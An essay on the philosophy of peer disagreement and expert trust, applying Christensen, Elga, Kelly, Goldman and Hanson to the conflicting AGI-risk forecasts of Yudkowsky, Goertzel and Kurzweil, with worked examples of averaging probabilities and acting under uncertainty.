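In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher David Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it's $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks that each should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

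The two friends are epistemic peers, meaning they have equally good evidence and judgment on the question. Conciliationism is the view that you should move substantially towards a peer's opinion when you learn that they disagree with you.

The fact that you have just done the sum and got $43 doesn't show that your friend is wrong, because she has just done it too and got $45. Christensen compares this to two friends whose watches show 4:10 and 4:20. If both watches have always kept good time, the one on your own wrist is no more likely to be right. Before the meal, you would have said that if you disagreed, either of you was equally likely to be wrong. You already knew then that you would find your own calculation convincing, so finding it convincing now isn't new evidence that you are right.

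Christensen concludes that you should explain the disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. You can still dismiss some opinions on this view. If your friend had said each share was $450, more than the whole bill, you could keep your answer, because you have compared $450 with the total and she almost certainly has not. That check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) similarly argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races. You have no reason to think either of you is the better judge, and nobody tells you the results. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. Elga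 considers it absurd to reach that conclusion only by comparing your opinions with your friend's.

### Does the original evidence still count?

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Thomas Kelly objects that this rule ignores the evidence the two people started with. He describes two people who have studied the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 20%, which is what the evidence supports, while the other misreads the evidence and gives it 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, and the person who reasoned well must move as far as the one who reasoned badly. Two people can also be wrong in the same direction. If the evidence supports only 30%, but one says 70% and the other 90%, they will settle on 80%, and under the rule that is reasonable merely because they split the difference.

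Kelly thinks you should take your peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another. They study it independently, and all of them call it unsound. They are wrong, but the mathematician should still become less confident, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. Kelly thinks that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it. In the example with 20% and 80%, both people should therefore end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. His view falls between conciliationism and the steadfast view, which holds that you may keep your opinion despite a peer's disagreement if your reasoning was sound.

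Kelly's view also avoids Elga's argument, because it implies that you should favor yourself only when the evidence really does support you, not in every disagreement. But people who have misread the evidence usually think it supports them too, so the view is hard to apply unless you already know the right answer. Yudkowsky and Goertzel, for example, each believe that they are the one who read the evidence correctly.

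Another problem for conciliationism is that able philosophers disagree about it. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who gives peers equal weight must become less confident in that rule on meeting a peer who rejects it. In an earlier version of the paper, he argues that the rule then gives incoherent advice in many cases. For example, it would require you to split the difference over the restaurant bill and also to doubt whether you should. A defender could exempt the rule from its own advice, but would need a better reason than wanting to save it. Christensen told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he is less sure of conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but joked that he was probably still "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be".

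This objection is stronger against the exact rule than against the general idea. Kelly agrees that two people who watched the same race and saw different horses win should both suspend judgment, so he, Christensen and Elga mostly disagree about how much you should change your confidence in harder cases.

### Are Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil peers?

Elga thinks it is much harder to establish that someone is your peer in political and moral disputes than in disputes about restaurant bills, where friends can use a calculator to find out who is usually right. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and also about whether people have souls and how important rights are in ethics. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and still think that Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions. She therefore has no reason to expect Beth to be right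 about abortion as often as she is, and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel are in much the same position. They disagree about the chance of disaster and about most of the questions it depends on, such as how fragile human values are. By Elga's reasoning, neither has to treat the other as a peer. If Yudkowsky thinks Goertzel is wrong often enough, he should even become more confident when Goertzel disagrees with him.

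That result is suspiciously convenient for both of them. Yudkowsky can't show that he is the better judge of AGI by pointing to other claims about AGI that Goertzel also disputes, any more than you can check your watch against a clock you set by it. If he generally overestimates danger, that would affect his answers to all the related questions at once. Goertzel's optimism could likewise affect all of his own answers. Elga explains why each man feels entitled to discount the other, but a reader who hasn't taken a side on the related questions can't discount either of them on these grounds.

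Christensen has another example that fits the three men better. Two doctors examine the same patient and consider two theories of the illness, one simpler and one that fits the data better. One doctor gives the simpler theory 65% and the other gives it 35%. After a long discussion, they realize that they agree about the facts but weigh simplicity and fit differently. Christensen thinks that neither doctor can comfortably keep their own figure unless they find some fault with the other's way of weighing the evidence.

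Kurzweil gives most weight to long trends, Yudkowsky to arguments about what could break them, and Goertzel to what he has learned from trying to build minds. Each would need to show that his kind of evidence is the better guide to a technology that has never existed, and none has been able to. Nobody knows how often any of the three would be right about superintelligence, so they aren't peers in the sense of the restaurant example, where past bills show that each friend is right about half the time when they disagree. There is therefore no good argument for moving exactly halfway between them, but it is hard to see how any of them could justify near-certainty.

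### Goldman's tests for outsiders

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

**Arguments.** Novices usually can't judge an expert's technical claims, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to. The first expert probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, which skilled debaters can have without knowing the subject. By this test, Yudkowsky does better than Kurzweil on what happens after AGI, because Kurzweil's replies in 2002 hardly explained why much faster minds wouldn't change his curve. The result is mixed between Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Muehlhauser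 conceded to Goertzel that nobody had published a rigorous enough argument for the Scary Idea, but Goertzel's objection about random minds doesn't address Yudkowsky's newer argument about gradient descent.

**Agreement.** Most surveyed researchers see less danger than Yudkowsky does, which counts against his near-certainty. But Goldman shows that additional experts on one side can add nothing. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of their combined support is the product of two ratios:

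- P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)
- P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If X has an 80% chance of believing H when it is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the ratio for X is 4, and someone who started at 50% should move to 80% on learning X's opinion. If Y copies X, the ratio for Y is 1, and learning Y's opinion changes nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. If Y is as reliable as X and reached the same view independently, the ratio for Y is also 4, the product is 16, and the person who started at 50% should move to 94%.

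Many people who share Yudkowsky's fears learned them from him or from LessWrong, and many who share Kurzweil's expectations learned them from his books. Their agreement adds little evidence unless they also looked for mistakes in the arguments and would have noticed any that were there. Concern from Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks, is probably stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than concern from another LessWrong reader, though Hinton's estimates of the risk are far lower than Yudkowsky's.

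**Credentials.** Goertzel and Kurzweil have degrees, and Yudkowsky has none. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award them certify that someone has learned what they consider the basic facts and methods of a field. No field has accepted methods for predicting what a superintelligence would do, so degrees are little help in deciding whose predictions to trust.

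**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without researchers lying for money.

All three have a lot at stake. A ban on AGI would end Goertzel's main projects, and he hopes AGI will cure diseases and extend life. Kurzweil's reputation depends heavily on the dates he has predicted. He will be in his late nineties in 2045, so he has reason to hope that medicine advances as fast as he predicts. Yudkowsky's institute has relied on donors who fear AI, and if he is wrong, he has spent most of his adult life on a mistake. Each may also enjoy thinking that the future of the world depends on his own subject.

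Yudkowsky first set out to hasten AI, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation of how he came to be worried. This counts in his favor, though his interests could still help explain why he has stayed worried. Goldman says that comparing experts' interests is useful when one expert has a noticeably stronger interest than the other, but it is hard to say that of any of these three.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge now. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. So far, though, the claims by Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil that anyone can check are mostly about the pace of AI, not what a superintelligence would want.

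The more recent paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether tests like Goldman's reliably give novices a better-justified judgment. That doubt seems reasonable here. A novice who applies all five of Goldman's tests finds a few small advantages for different thinkers on different questions, but no good reason to adopt any one thinker's whole outlook.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on deferring to others

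Yudkowsky has long denied that he should move his beliefs towards those of everyone who disagrees with him. He calls the opposing position the modesty argument, which LessWrong's *Modesty Argument* defines as the claim that when rational people know they disagree about a simple matter of fact, each should adjust towards the other until they agree. It was inspired by Robert Aumann's proof that ideal reasoners with the same priors (the probabilities they assigned before weighing the evidence) can't knowingly disagree.

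In *The Modesty Argument* (December 2006), Yudkowsky says he doesn't think the theorem fits this procedure. He is sometimes willing to follow it, but he decides case by case and makes no concession to creationists. In *The rhythm of disagreement* (2008), he reviews his disagreements with experts, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He is more reluctant to oppose a large majority than a narrow one, and more reluctant outside his own field than within it.

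In his later book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky distinguishes humility, by which he means avoiding overconfidence, from a general reluctance to rely on your own understanding of how something works when others disagree. He thinks warnings about overconfidence can make people too timid, and that someone who doubts their own ability should run a small test before assuming they will fail. This is good advice about starting a company or learning a skill, but it helps less with superintelligence, because nobody can run a small test of whether one would kill everyone.

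*Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, explains what is wrong with deferring to others as a general rule. If you meet someone who follows the same rule and is just as confident of the opposite view, you both have to drop to about 50% confidence, however strong your reasons were. And whatever you believe, somebody better placed to judge almost certainly disagrees, so you would end up deferring on everything.

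The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in their debates about AI, defended modesty for years. He returned to the subject in *On Disagreement, Again* after rereading *Inadequate Equilibria*, and he still thinks that when two equally able people compare separate analyses of a question, both should expect to end up somewhere in between. You can easily find biases in an opponent, but the opponent can usually find different ones in you. Hanson suggests asking whether you actually defer to most people who do better than you on your own tests of intelligence and knowledge. If you don't, you are probably being stubborn. Yudkowsky's use of many-worlds against his critics suggests that he would do badly by this standard.

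But Hanson now accepts some exceptions. When his wife wakes him to say that he is snoring, he often denies it, and she can safely ignore his denial because he is half asleep. He and Yudkowsky also agree that personal feelings and experiences are too weak as evidence to justify most people's confidence in God. Hanson suspects that believers examine this evidence leniently because the people around them reward belief. His new rule is that someone with no more expertise than others may reject their consensus only with specific, strong evidence that the subject makes most people think badly. You can't conclude that people are thinking badly just because they disagree with you. He also warns that some people are too fond of unpopular ideas.

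Yudkowsky could argue that AI researchers can't think clearly about whether their life's work will kill everyone, and that fear of looking foolish once kept many of them quiet. Both are plausible. But about half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, so many researchers can consider the possibility. Yudkowsky would need specific evidence of a bias that lets people accept a 10% risk of catastrophe but stops them from accepting one close to 100%. His critics could say that his followers like feeling that they are among the few who know the truth, but they would need specific evidence too.

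Hanson also thinks people may disagree more freely if they know a subject about as well as anyone but lack recognized credentials, and work in a field where being right brings no quick reward. His reason is that the world hasn't yet listened to them. This describes Yudkowsky in the early 2000s well. But Hanson adds that such people should respect base rates and test their views as quickly and severely as they can, and Yudkowsky's critics complain that he has offered few tests of his.

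The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a simpler method on Econlib (2008). When he argues with people who know more than he does, he asks them what he would conclude if he had read everything they have. They rarely say that he would agree with them. If someone he trusts does say so, he thinks he should change his mind at once. Caplan admits that his method lets everyone keep treating their own prior as special, and a commenter pointed out that he had told ordinary voters to defer to economists.

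Caplan's question is still useful because it separates disagreements that more reading would resolve from those it wouldn't. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment did the reading and hardly changed their minds, which suggests that they and the concerned group differed more in their priors than in what they had read.

### Two ways to average two forecasts

Someone who wants to move halfway toward an opponent's estimate still has to decide how to calculate the midpoint. At the end of the 2023 experiment, the median estimate of the risk was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned participants. The plain average of these is about 10%.

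You can also average the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root:

√(1/832 × 1/4) ≈ 1/58

Odds of 1 to 58 are a probability of about 1.7%, roughly a sixth of the plain average.

The plain average makes sense if you think only one forecaster has the right picture of the world, but you can't tell which. If each forecaster's figure has a 50% chance of being the one to use, your own estimate has to be about 10%. Averaging the log-odds makes sense if both forecasters are trying to read the same evidence and are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low.

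The rules react very differently to a more extreme skeptic, such as Claire from the 2023 experiment, whose figure is in the last row.

| Skeptic | Concerned | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.54% |
| 0.0000001% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.0016% |

The plain average barely changes with how confident the skeptic is. In the log-odds average, one very confident person can outweigh everyone else, and if anyone says exactly 0%, as LeCun reportedly has, the result is 0%.

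Since the two groups seemed to differ in how they think about the future in general, it is natural to suppose that one of them has the wrong picture, which favors the plain average. But the weights don't have to be equal. Someone who thought the skeptics' picture was 80% likely to be right would arrive at about 4%. Kelly takes the equal weight view to mean plain averaging, so that an agnostic at 50% and an atheist at 10% would both move to 30%. Elga says his view doesn't generally call for plain averaging, because you may trust the same person more on some subjects than on others.

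Both rules go wrong when people have separate evidence. Suppose two investigators start by giving a hypothesis 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds an independent clue that triples the odds, raising their estimate to 25%. Either kind of average would leave them at 25%. But if they combine the clues, the odds rise ninefold to even, and both should say 50%.

### Opinions from the same source

Averaging many people's opinions works best when their mistakes are unrelated, since some will guess too high and others too low. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone makes the same error. If the errors of *n* equally reliable people all correlate with each other at ρ, averaging their opinions is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

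n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three people whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent people, and adding more people with the same correlation soon adds little.

| Correlation | 3 people | 10 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kelly gives the example of G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all the philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Roughly, analytic truths depend only on the meanings of words, and synthetic truths depend on facts. The students had presumably adopted their teachers' views, so the number of philosophers on each side would be little evidence of whether the distinction is sound.

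Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Kurzweil know one another's work well, so their agreement that AGI will come this century is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. Nobody has measured how closely their errors correlate, so the correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. Surveys have the same problem, because asking 1,580 researchers instead of 100 measures the field's opinion more precisely but doesn't remove any mistake that most of the field has learned from the same papers.

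People can also count an opinion twice without meaning to. Commenters on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguish between your impression, which rests only on the evidence and arguments as you see them, and your belief, which also takes account of what others think. Suppose ten people have an impression of 2%, but all state 10% because they respect the same worried expert. A pollster would find ten people who agree on 10%, and anyone who deferred to the poll would be deferring mostly to that expert. It is better to pool people's impressions and then act on the resulting belief.

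### Acting on a forecast you doubt

Christensen's example of the doctors also shows that lower confidence can be a reason to act differently without being a reason to do nothing. Suppose the patient needs treatment, each theory of the illness calls for a different one, and the treatment for the simpler theory is extremely painful. A doctor who gives that theory 65% should prescribe the painful treatment if it has a much better chance of saving the patient's life. If the other doctor's opinion lowers the figure to 50%, and the treatments are otherwise alike, the painful one no longer has an advantage, so the doctor should prescribe the other.

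A similar calculation shows how much confidence an expensive precaution requires. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam above a town. One puts the chance that it will fail this winter at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. A failure would cost $1 billion, and lowering the water would prevent it.

| Estimate | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worried engineer | 20% | $200 million |
| Plain average | 10% | $100 million |
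| Log-odds average | 1.7% | $17 million |
| Unworried engineer | 0.12% | $1.2 million |

If lowering the water costs $5 million, the town should do it whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%. Both averages are well above that. The worried engineer could cut the original estimate by more than nine-tenths, to 1.7%, and still recommend lowering the water. If lowering the water costs $50 million, the chance has to be above 5%, and only one of the averages is. The town would then have to decide which way of combining the estimates made more sense, or pay for another inspection.

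Some measures against dangerous AI also demand more sacrifice than others. Independent audits are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so someone at 1.7% and someone at 20% can both support them. A worldwide halt would mean giving up much more, especially if Goertzel is right about the diseases AGI could cure, so people have to agree more closely about the danger to agree on a halt. They also have to agree that the measure would work. If lowering the water had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the failure, it would justify only a tenth of the sacrifice it would if it were certain to work.

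### Why disagreement favors neither side

Learning that able people disagree about whether AI will kill everyone gives someone who puts the probability at 99% a reason to lower it, and someone at 0.1% the same kind of reason to raise it. Someone who had already reached 10% from the arguments may have little reason to move, since there are able people on both sides. The disagreement doesn't imply that there is no need to worry yet, as people sometimes argue, and the fact that some experts expect disaster doesn't imply that disaster is likely, as others argue.

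Disagreement isn't a reason to settle on 50% either. Only one of extinction, prosperity alongside well-raised AGIs, and a merger with machines can be humanity's main outcome, so giving each 50% would total 150%. Giving each a third would add up to 100%, but the estimate would then depend on how many thinkers the reader had heard of. A reader who put extinction at one in three because three thinkers disagreed would have to lower it to one in four after reading Hanson, who expects emulated brains to come first.
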